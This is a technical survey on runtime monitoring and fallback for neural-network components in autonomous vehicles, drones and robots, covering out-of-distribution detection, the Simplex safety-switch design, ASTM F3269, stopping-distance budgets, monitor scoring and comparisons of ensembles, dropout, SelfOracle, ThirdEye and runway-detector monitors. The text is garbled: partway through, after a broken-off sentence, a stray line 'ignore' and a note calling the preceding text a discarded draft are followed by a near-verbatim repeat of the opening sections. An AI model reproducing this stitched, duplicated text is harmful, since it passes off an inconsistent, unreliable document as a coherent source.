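# Runtime monitoring and fallback for learned components in autonomous vehicles and robots

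## Learned components, what can go wrong, and how a runtime safeguard works

Runtime monitoring means checking an automated machine's software while the machine operates. Fallback is what the machine does when a check fails, which may be to change a single command, hand control to a simpler program, stop, or ask a person for help. Avionics engineers have long relied on both. Cars, drones and robots now also need them because much of their software consists of neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from training on examples, so no engineer writes a full specification of what it should do, and nobody can check it line by line against one. Any part of the system that gets its behaviour from training is called a learned component.

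### Where the networks sit and how training produces them

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous machine into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) record the surroundings. Perception software turns these recordings into a list of labelled objects and their positions, and prediction software estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a trajectory, and low-level controllers convert it into steering, braking or motor commands. Neural networks are hardest to avoid in perception. According to Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, no other method can find pedestrians in ordinary colour images of an uncontrolled street. For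 prediction and planning, engineers can use hand-written rules, learned networks or a mixture of the two.

They can also merge stages. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes an end-to-end design in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. Other designs merge only some stages. In "direct perception", a network outputs a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a conventional controller uses them to drive the car. The driving network ChauffeurNet instead receives a view from above with the objects already marked, and handles only motion prediction and path planning. The choice of design affects what a safeguard can inspect. A modular system exposes an object list and a planned trajectory, and a separate program can check whether each is plausible. With an end-to-end network,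 the safeguard can inspect the input, the internal values and the final command.

Most perception networks are trained with supervised learning. Engineers collect N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), such as an image and the correct boxes around its pedestrians, and adjust the network f to make the average error (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where ℓ measures how far an answer is from the correct one. If the pairs are independent draws from some distribution P_train, engineers can expect a well-built network to also do well on new draws from P_train, but this gives them no basis for expecting it to do well on data from other distributions.

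Reinforcement learning uses rewards, rather than correct answers, to train a policy π, a function from the machine's state to its next action. At each step, the policy selects an action aₜ in state sₜ, the state changes to sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the machine receives a reward rₜ. Training adjusts π to maximize the expected sum of rewards. This creates two risks specific to policies. The policy is trained only on the states that happened to be visited during training, and the reward may not match what the designers wanted.

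### Three anomalies, and how they come apart

Three things can go wrong with a learned component during operation. It can receive an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike its training data. It can make a faulty prediction about the present scene or what will happen next. It can also choose an unsafe action.

A dog crossing the road is a simple example of an OOD input. Many street-scene networks are trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled images whose categories do not include dogs. Ferreira and colleagues explain that such a network must assign the dog's pixels to one of the categories it has, so it cannot label them correctly.

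A learned model can make faulty predictions even when its inputs are not unusual. Suppose a drone uses a learned model to predict how it will move in response to its motor commands. As the motors wear, the relation between the model's inputs and the correct output changes, so its predictions become less accurate, even though the commands and sensor readings it receives may look much as they did in training.

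A learned driving policy can choose an unsafe action even when perception and prediction are correct. For example, a car might correctly locate a pedestrian and forecast her path, but still accelerate because its policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward function that rewarded progress and seldom penalised near misses. A monitor on the perception network would not detect this failure because perception worked correctly.

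Two more cases show why these anomalies should be treated separately. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images will encounter people in winter coats. Those images are unlike the training data, but if the detector still finds the people, the unfamiliarity is harmless. Networks also make many errors on familiar material. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was right on close to 91% of test images. The roughly one in eleven it got wrong were not OOD, since the test images came from the same source as the training data.

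Statisticians classify changes in data by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y has changed. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same, as when a camera network trained on daytime images runs at night. In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, as with the worn motors. A monitor that checks only x may detect the change from day to night but not the change caused by the worn motors.

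Another boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the designers intend the system to work. Safety claims about the system hold only within the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training pictures for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that has enough pictures, because the training settings that gave the best overall score happened to work poorly for that sign. Checking that the car is in Europe addresses only the first of these three cases.

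### Unfamiliarity matters through its effect on the task

If unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can produce errors, a monitor that measures unfamiliarity is measuring only a proxy for risk. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should judge the whole machine by how it performs its task, because a learned model is one component in a feedback loop. The harm an error does depends on how the rest of the system responds to it and on the state the machine is in. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away will probably fly on without incident, but one that fails to detect a nearby tree may hit it. A score for how strange the image looks does not show which miss is more dangerous, and it may well be higher for the bird. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a monitor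 has to determine how uncertainty in the component affects the system's decision.

Autonomous vehicles and robots add two considerations that image-recognition research can usually ignore. The first is how long errors last. A car normally meets one kind of weather per trip, so its errors come in runs. Missing an object for one frame may do no harm, but a detector that fails in the dark will keep failing until morning. The number of consecutive misses that can be tolerated depends on the machine. The second is that a robot cannot abstain the way a classifier can when it declines to label a picture. A drone in the air has to do something next, even when its monitor reports that the vision system is unreliable.

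The argument seems right to me in outline, and it is expensive to act on.

ignore

The text above is a draft that broke off and should be discarded. The complete section follows.

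## Learned components, what can go wrong, and how a runtime safeguard works

Runtime monitoring means checking an automated machine's software while the machine operates. Fallback is what the machine does when a check fails. It may change a single command, hand control to a simpler program, stop, or ask a person for help. Avionics engineers have long relied on both. Cars, drones and robots now also need them because much of their software consists of neural networks. These are learned components, meaning parts of the system whose behaviour comes from training on examples. No engineer therefore writes a full specification of what a network should do, and nobody can check it line by line against one.

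### Where the networks sit and how training produces them

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous machine into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) record the surroundings. Perception software turns these recordings into a list of labelled objects and their positions, and prediction software estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a trajectory, and low-level controllers convert it into steering, braking or motor commands. Neural networks are hardest to avoid in perception. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), no other method can find pedestrians in ordinary colour images of an uncontrolled street. For prediction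 and planning, engineers can use hand-written rules, learned networks or a mixture of the two.

Learned components can also merge stages. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes an end-to-end design in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration commands. Other designs merge only some of the stages. In "direct perception", a network outputs a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a conventional controller does the rest. The driving network ChauffeurNet receives a top-down view with objects already marked, and handles only motion prediction and path planning. The choice of design affects what a safeguard can inspect. A modular system exposes an object list and a planned trajectory, which a separate program can test for plausibility, while an end-to-end network exposes only its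 input, internal values and final command.

Engineers train most perception networks by supervised learning. They collect N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), for instance an image and the correct boxes around its pedestrians, and adjust the network f to make the average error (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. If the pairs are independent draws from some distribution P_train, a well-built network will also do well on average on new draws from P_train, but this does not guarantee that it will do well on draws from any other distribution.

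Reinforcement learning uses rewards, without needing correct answers, to train a policy π, a function from the machine's state to its next action. At each step the policy selects an action aₜ in state sₜ, the surroundings move to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the machine receives a reward rₜ. Training adjusts π to maximize the expected sum of rewards. A policy therefore has two risks of its own. It is trained only on the states that training happened to visit, and it is optimized for what the designers rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted.

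### Three anomalies, and how they come apart

Three things can go wrong with a learned component during operation. It can receive an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike its training data. It can make a faulty prediction about the present scene or about what will happen next. It can also choose an unsafe action.

A dog is a simple example of an OOD input. Many street-scene networks learn from Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled images whose categories do not include dogs. Ferreira and colleagues explain that when a dog crosses the road, such a network cannot label it correctly, because it must assign the dog's pixels to one of the categories it has.

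A learned model can make faulty predictions on ordinary inputs if the relation between input and correct output has changed since training. Suppose a drone uses a learned model to predict how it will move in response to its motor commands. As the motors wear, the predictions become less accurate, although the commands and sensor readings may look much as they did in training.

A driving policy can choose an unsafe action even when the car has correctly located a pedestrian and forecast her path. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might still accelerate because its reward favoured progress and seldom penalised near misses. A monitor on the perception network would correctly find no fault, since the error is in the policy.

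Two more cases show why these anomalies should be treated separately. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images will encounter people in winter coats. Those images are unlike its training data, but the difference is harmless if the detector still finds the people. Networks also make many errors on familiar inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was right on close to 91% of test images. It got roughly one in eleven wrong even though the test images came from the same source as the training data and so were not OOD.

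Statisticians classify changes in data by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y has changed. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same, as when engineers train a camera network by day and run it at night. In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, as with the worn motors. A monitor that checks only x may detect the change from day to night, but it cannot detect the change caused by the worn motors.

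The operational design domain (ODD) is a further boundary. It is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the designers intend the system to work, and safety claims about the system hold only within it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign because the sign is outside the ODD. It may also fail on a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD, because the training set has too few pictures of it. Even with enough pictures, the network may not learn a sign if the training settings that gave the best overall score worked poorly for that sign. Checking whether the car is in Europe guards against only the first of these failures.

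### Unfamiliarity matters through its effect on the task

If unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can produce errors, a monitor that measures unfamiliarity is measuring a proxy. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should judge the whole machine by how it performs its task, because a learned model is one component in a feedback loop. The consequences of an error depend on what the rest of the system does with it and on the state the machine is in. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away will probably fly on without incident, but one that fails to detect a nearby tree may hit it. A score for how unfamiliar the image looks cannot show which miss is more dangerous, and it may well be higher for the bird. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a monitor has to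 work out how uncertainty in the component affects the system's decision.

Vehicles and robots raise two problems that image-recognition research can usually ignore. First, a car normally meets one kind of weather per trip, so its errors come in runs. A detector that drops an object for one frame may do no harm, but one that fails in the dark will keep failing until morning. How many consecutive misses are tolerable depends on the machine. Second, a classifier can decline to label a picture, but a drone in the air has to do something next, even when its monitor reports that the vision system is unreliable.

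The argument is sound in outline but difficult to put into practice. To tell the distant bird from the nearby tree, a monitor needs an estimate of distance, which has to come from another sensor because the detector has missed the object. A monitor designed around one vehicle's speed and brakes also has to be redesigned for the next vehicle, whereas one that only estimates whether the detector is wrong can move with the detector. Ferreira and colleagues consider this kind of generic monitor a good aim, though they too see more promise in using the context of the application.

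Sinha and colleagues report no experiments, but the survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes two results that support them. Dreossi and colleagues found that a learned obstacle detector's errors endangered a car only at certain combinations of speed and distance. Haq and colleagues used simulation, where the network's outputs steer the car and so change its next inputs, and found safety violations that offline tests of the same kind of network had not revealed. Counting a network's errors on recorded data therefore does not show which errors are dangerous, and it can miss dangers that appear only when the network's outputs control the car.

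### Detection, decision and response

A runtime safeguard runs as a loop with three stages. The detection stage computes a score from sensor data, the learned component's outputs or internal values, or the vehicle's motion. The decision stage compares the score with a threshold and selects whether to continue or use a particular fallback. The response stage then sends the corresponding command to the motors or brakes. The loop repeats, starting from the result of that command.

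The most explicit engineering account of this loop comes from aviation. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) describes how to surround an uncertified function, such as a neural network, with parts that meet the usual aerospace requirements. The standards organisation ASTM wrote it with drones in mind.

- An input manager discards invalid readings, cross-checks sensors against one another, and passes the checked data to the monitor and the recovery function.
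- The safety monitor watches the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and sends the switch exactly one selection at any moment.
- The switch obeys only the monitor, and lets through only the output of the source that the monitor has selected.
- The recovery function works from checked data alone, and must have a command ready at the moment of selection.

Control engineers call this kind of switching between an untrusted and a trusted controller the Simplex architecture. It is meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state, one in which it can remain with acceptably low risk. For an automated road vehicle that cannot continue its trip, the corresponding goal is a stable stop, called the minimal risk condition.

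ASTM sets an inner limit, the trigger threshold, which activates the recovery function when crossed, and an outer limit. Crossing the outer limit means that the safeguard has failed, so recovery has to happen between the two. The standard also defines the conditions a safeguard covers. These are the overlap, D_M ∩ D_R, between the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour (D_M) and the set in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe (D_R). Even a perfect fog detector therefore doesn't extend the safeguard to fog if the drone has no way of flying or landing safely in it.

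### The time budget

Each stage of the loop takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving. Take a car at speed v that needs a time t to detect a problem and decide to brake, and then slows at a constant rate a. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that takes 0.4 s to detect and decide, then brakes at 6 m/s², travels 12 m before it begins to slow and 75 m while slowing, a total of 87 m. This leaves out the delay while brake pressure builds, so a real car needs somewhat more distance.

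If a stationary obstacle is 80 m ahead when it first becomes visible, the car hits it at about 9 m/s even though the monitor makes no mistake. The alarm is correct but comes too late for the car to stop.

Designers can shorten the stopping distance by speeding up detection or making the car drive slower. Every tenth of a second saved in detection shortens it by 3 m at this speed. A monitor that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes, but waiting for four extra frames from a camera that takes ten a second adds 12 m. Driving slower helps far more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 15 m/s the same car needs 25 m to stop. For this reason ASTM requires designers to account for the whole sequence, from sensor input through detection to the end of the recovery, and not just the monitor's delay.

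### How engineers score a monitor

A monitor that raises alarms is a yes-or-no classifier, and engineers score it with the usual four counts. A true alarm (true positive, TP) is one raised when the system is failing or about to fail. A false alarm (false positive, FP) is one raised when the system would have behaved acceptably. A missed failure (false negative, FN) is a failure without an alarm, and a correct silence (true negative, TN) is acceptable behaviour without one.

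| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN): the share of failures that drew an alarm |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP): the share of alarms that were right |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN): the share of acceptable cases that drew an alarm |
| AUROC | The probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one |
| Lead time | The time between an alarm and the failure it predicts |

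If a test contains 80 failures and the monitor raises 50 alarms, 40 of them correct, its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 0.8. Both figures change with the alarm threshold. AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds, with 0.5 equal to chance and 1 a perfect score. It is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how a monitor will behave in a vehicle, where it has to run at a single threshold. Precision also falls as failures become rarer, and AUROC does not reflect this.

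All these numbers depend on what the tester counts as anomalous, which may be every OOD input or only the inputs the network got wrong. Ferreira and colleagues favour counting errors, and note that researchers can use the same test data either way by swapping the labels. The same monitor can then score well at detecting OOD inputs but badly at detecting errors. If the network outputs a steering angle, the tester also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, since every angle is off by some amount.

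Engineers can check alarms against the time budget by measuring lead time in runs where nothing intervenes. The car in the example needs 75 m to stop once braking begins, and without braking it would cover that distance in 2.5 s. An alarm less than 2.5 s before the collision counts as a true alarm and raises recall, but it comes too late to prevent the crash if braking is the only response.

### What the standards ask for, and why testing beforehand is not enough

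Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to learned components in cars. ISO 26262, the functional-safety series within ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that loses power. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. A camera and computer with no faults can still miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448, the standard in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) on the safety of the intended functionality, covers that kind of hazard. Manufacturers who follow it show that insufficient specification or performance creates no unreasonable risk, and its guidance extends to activities after the vehicle is in use.

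ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024), which covers artificial intelligence, adapts both approaches to learned components. It calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI elements of a particular vehicle pose no unreasonable risk, and it has a separate chapter on measures during operation. It does not include a detailed list of properties that every system must have because, according to the introduction to the August 2024 draft, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. F3269 is more specific about architecture. It requires a monitor, a switch, a recovery function and a defined threshold, and recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, but does not give a figure.

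As of early December 2026, the current editions are ISO 26262:2018, ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, and all three are marked for revision. A draft replacement for Part 8 of ISO 26262 went to ballot on 14 October 2026, and work on a new ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July. ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active.

Learned components need runtime safeguards because manufacturers cannot fully verify them before release. Ferreira and colleagues explain that camera images have so many dimensions that no test campaign can cover a complete ODD. Hodge and colleagues point out that the most dangerous situations are often too expensive or too hazardous to record, so they are scarce in both training and test data. Fully assuring a reinforcement-learning policy would mean exploring every state-action pair. The system and its surroundings also change after testing, as sensor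 mounts loosen, lenses blur, and owners take cars to countries they were not designed for.

ASTM warns designers not to use runtime checks as a substitute for good design of the function they guard. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function themselves need assurance before release, to a level that depends on how much harm a failure of the guarded function could do.

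## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions

The detection stage of a safeguard needs a score that rises when the learned component is likely to be wrong. The probability a classifier outputs with each label is a poor guide to whether the label is correct, so researchers have built monitors that examine the input, the network's internal values or the spread of several predictions.

### What a network's own probability leaves out

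The last layer of a classifier computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each of its K categories. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest category probability is low. It can miss unknown objects because the network divides all the probability among the categories it was trained on. If an unknown object resembles one category more than the others, that category gets most of the probability. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show a lidar network labelling an armchair in the road as road surface. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, put chairs, buckets and other objects on real roads and found that the networks they tested tended to give these objects familiar labels with high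 confidence.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first category a probability of 0.79, and so do logits of 12, 10 and 10, although the network's response is far stronger in the second case. Some monitors therefore use the logits directly, taking either the largest logit or the energy score, −log Σ exp(zᵢ), which is about −2.2 in the first case and −12.2 in the second. Another option is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, but it is computed from the softmax probabilities and so is also the same in both cases.

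A network that steers a car usually outputs an angle without a probability. It is also hard to tell whether a single angle is wrong. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that the right angle for a bend depends on the car's speed, and that angles should be judged by whether a series of them takes the car off the road. Their monitor examines the camera images and does not use the steering network.

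### Reconstruction error

Their monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. An encoder f compresses an image x into a much shorter code z = f(x), and a decoder g expands the code into a reconstruction x′ = g(z). Training on ordinary driving images makes x′ resemble x. Because the code is short, the autoencoder can reproduce only the kinds of pattern it has learned to encode, and an unfamiliar image should come out badly. For an image W pixels wide and H high, with C colour channels, the score is the mean squared difference:

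d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (xᵢⱼ꜀ − x′ᵢⱼ꜀)²

Stocco and Calzana knew of no earlier work that estimated a driving network's confidence during a drive to predict its failures. Their system, SelfOracle, predicts a failure when an autoencoder's reconstruction error crosses a threshold. They set the threshold from errors recorded in normal driving, where the false-alarm rate was 1%. They tested SelfOracle in the Udacity simulator, with cars whose networks had learned to steer by copying a human driver. The networks and the autoencoder had trained in normal conditions, and the tests added darkness, rain and snow. In 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 seconds ahead. On one track, the reconstruction error stayed low in sunshine, rose moderately in light rain, when the car began to stray from the centre of the road, and crossed the threshold in heavy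 rain at night, when the car left the road.

The autoencoder and the steering network share only their training images, so the reconstruction error can stay low while a badly trained steering network steers the vehicle off a familiar road. The method can also miss small obstacles, because the score averages the error over the whole image. In an image of 80 by 160 pixels, an obstacle 8 pixels square covers only 0.5% of the pixels.

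Ordinary variation also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, especially outdoors. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* that normal variation in sparse lidar scans can produce large reconstruction errors, while an unusual combination of features can produce only a small error.

### Distance from the training data

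A monitor can also compare what happens inside the network with what happened there on the training data. Engineers choose a layer, run the training inputs through the network and record the layer's values as a vector h. They then compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors. For a new input x, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ).

The covariance matters because internal values tend to move together. Suppose two of them each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but (1, 1) gets a score of about 1 because it fits the usual pattern, while (1, −1) gets a score of 20 because it doesn't.

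Jiang and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to improve on plain reconstruction error. Their network reconstructs 384 internal features for each location in a lidar scan, and they apply the distance to the vector of differences between the original and reconstructed features. Plain reconstruction error keeps only the length of that vector, so it loses information about which features changed together. Other feature monitors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or draw boxes around the values recorded during training and raise an alarm when a new value falls outside them.

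All of these distance-based methods depend on the chosen layer responding to whatever is unusual in the input. Training a network only to separate cars, people and road does not ensure that an unknown object will produce unusual internal values, and the distance stays small when the values look ordinary.

The monitor is also calibrated to one version of the network. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds camera images to a lidar monitor that scores points by their internal features. Its main design freezes the lidar network and the scoring rule. When both were allowed to continue training, the network's accuracy on known categories rose from 53% to 79%. But at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points, the share of normal points flagged rose from 11% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase in false alarms to the loss of the feature geometry for which the scoring rule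 had been calibrated. An update that improves a perception network can therefore make its monitor much less reliable unless engineers refit the monitor too.

### Disagreement between repeated predictions

Another family of monitors asks for the same prediction several times and measures the spread. With predictions ŷ₁ to ŷ_T and mean ȳ, the score is the variance

σ² = (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)².

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about an unfamiliar road. Repeated predictions are useful if they vary more where the training data was sparse.

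Monte Carlo dropout gets repeated predictions for the same input from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, which keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. If they leave it on, each pass uses a different random subset of neurons and gives a slightly different prediction.

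An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Training pulls them towards the same answers on the examples they share but leaves them freer to differ on other inputs. Suppose five steering networks output 4.0°, 4.1°, 3.9°, 4.0° and 4.0° on a familiar bend, and −6°, 1°, 3°, 9° and 13° on the same bend under snow. The mean is 4° both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.06° to 6.6°. This comparison also works for networks that predict a robot's next state, and reinforcement-learning researchers use it that way.

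The networks may agree even when they are wrong. If they all learned from scenes in which flat, low surfaces were road, they may all label a board lying on the road as road. Dropout is further limited because every sample is a variation on one set of weights. It also interferes with the network it monitors. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, discarded steering networks with dropout rates above 0.40 because those networks could not complete a lap. Ensembles don't change the original network's design, but they require training, storing and running several copies.

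### Attention maps

ThirdEye (Stocco et al., 2022) uses a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the steering output. On an ordinary road, one would expect the lane edges to stand out, and a scattered or unstable map suggests that the network is responding to something else. ThirdEye reduces the map to a single score, which can be a measure such as its average intensity, the error of an autoencoder trained on normal maps, or the change from frame to frame.

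Grewal and colleagues observe that such a score is only a proxy for the network's uncertainty. A map can highlight the correct lane markings while the network steers the wrong way. Computing a map for every frame is also slow.

### A comparison on 265 simulated failures

Grewal and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on recordings from the Udacity simulator that contained 265 failures. One group of recordings had extreme weather and darkness, and a second had milder rain, fog and snow. The third had sunny weather, but the researchers who made the recordings had deliberately damaged the steering network, for instance by training it inadequately. Grewal's team set a threshold for each monitor from normal sunny driving and checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure.

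Their main measure, F3, combines precision P with recall R:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 is the F-score (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) with β = 3, where P is precision and R is recall. A larger β gives recall more weight. A monitor that catches every failure but has false alarms half the time it raises one gets an F3 of 91 out of 100, while one that raises no false alarms but misses half the failures gets 53. Grewal and colleagues chose this weighting because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

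| Monitor | F3 at 1 s | F3 at 2 s | F3 at 3 s | Average F3 | Average precision | Average recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 96 | 93 | 80 | 90 | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96 | 94 | 85 | 92 | 79% | 96% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 94 | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 81 | 79 | 69 | 76 | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms |
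| Dropout, 128 samples | 81 | 74 | 67 | 74 | 36% | 88% | 46.9 ms |
| SelfOracle | 89 | 75 | 61 | 75 | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 69 | 66 | 62 | 66 | 24% | 88% | about 105 times slower than ensembles |

A third dropout setting, with 64 samples, averaged 73, so taking more samples did not help.

The averages obscure differences between test groups that fit the monitors' designs. SelfOracle, which examines only the images, had an F3 of 92 in extreme weather and 57 on the damaged networks. ThirdEye, which examines the steering network, scored 66 in extreme weather, 47 in mild weather and 84 on the damaged networks. The ensemble of 50 scored at least 90 in every group.

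Every monitor did worse when predicting failures further ahead. The hardest case was three seconds ahead in mild bad weather, where the ensemble of 50 caught 70% of failures and the ensemble of 10 caught 79%. The cars drove at 30 mph (about 13 m/s), and earlier work in the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at that speed.

The timings were measured on a desktop processor with 16 threads, using a very small network of about 4.7 MB. An ensemble of 50 needed 1.37 GB of memory, compared with 7.3 GB for ThirdEye and 27.6 GB for SelfOracle. SelfOracle's figure is so large for an autoencoder that it probably reflects the implementation more than the method. Even five copies of a modern perception network with hundreds of millions of weights would be a serious burden.

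The ranking is convincing for this set-up, but the numbers may not hold elsewhere. All the results come from one simulator and one kind of steering network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which only keeps a car in its lane. The table also uses the alarm threshold that gave each monitor its best result on the test failures, whereas an engineer has to choose the threshold before the failures happen. Picking the threshold afterwards probably favours dropout more than ensembles, since dropout got worse at stricter thresholds while the ensembles did well at all five tested.

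Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that even small ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. In extreme weather, though, the ensembles of 5 and 10 members had a precision of 42%, so more than half their alarms were false. The paper is also inconsistent about whether false alarms were counted in normal runs or in anomalous conditions. In either case, precision would be lower on real roads, because failures are far rarer there than in this test.

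The recordings of the damaged networks driving came from earlier work, whereas Grewal and colleagues trained new ensembles. The ensembles therefore appear to have scored images from drives on which a different network was steering. If so, their success on the damaged networks shows that their members disagree when a car has drifted into an unusual position, but not that they can measure the damaged network's own uncertainty.

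### Three monitors on a runway detector

Researchers commonly call all of these methods OOD detectors, whether they examine the input or the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter terms. An ODD monitor checks whether the machine is within its stated operating conditions. An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the network. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses the network's internal values or outputs to detect inputs on which the network will be wrong. Under these definitions, SelfOracle is an OOD monitor, while methods that use dropout, ensembles or feature distances are OMS monitors.

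Dario and colleagues built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

- The ODD monitor took the aircraft's position and attitude and checked that they lay within a standard approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles.
- The OOD monitor computed the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standard of the training set.
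- The OMS monitor used boxes drawn around the network's last-layer values from correct detections, and rejected a detection whose values fell outside them.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard that required its box to overlap the true one by at least 70%. Safety gain is the share of all test images on which the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected its result. Residual hazard is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted its result. Availability cost is the share on which the detector was correct but the monitor rejected its result. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these three measures.

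| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 28% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

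The monitors complement one another, as Dario and colleagues emphasize, because the combined gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains. But the last two columns show that only the OMS monitor clearly beat chance, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images. The ODD monitor rejected 21% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, while rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 21%. The OOD monitor was no better. With all three in use, the system still missed half the errors and discarded 39% of the detector's correct results.

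In the ODD monitor's defence, an engineer may want to reject images taken outside the approach cone even when the detector is right, because no safety claim holds there. Dario and colleagues also picked very simple monitors to illustrate the categories. They still conclude that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

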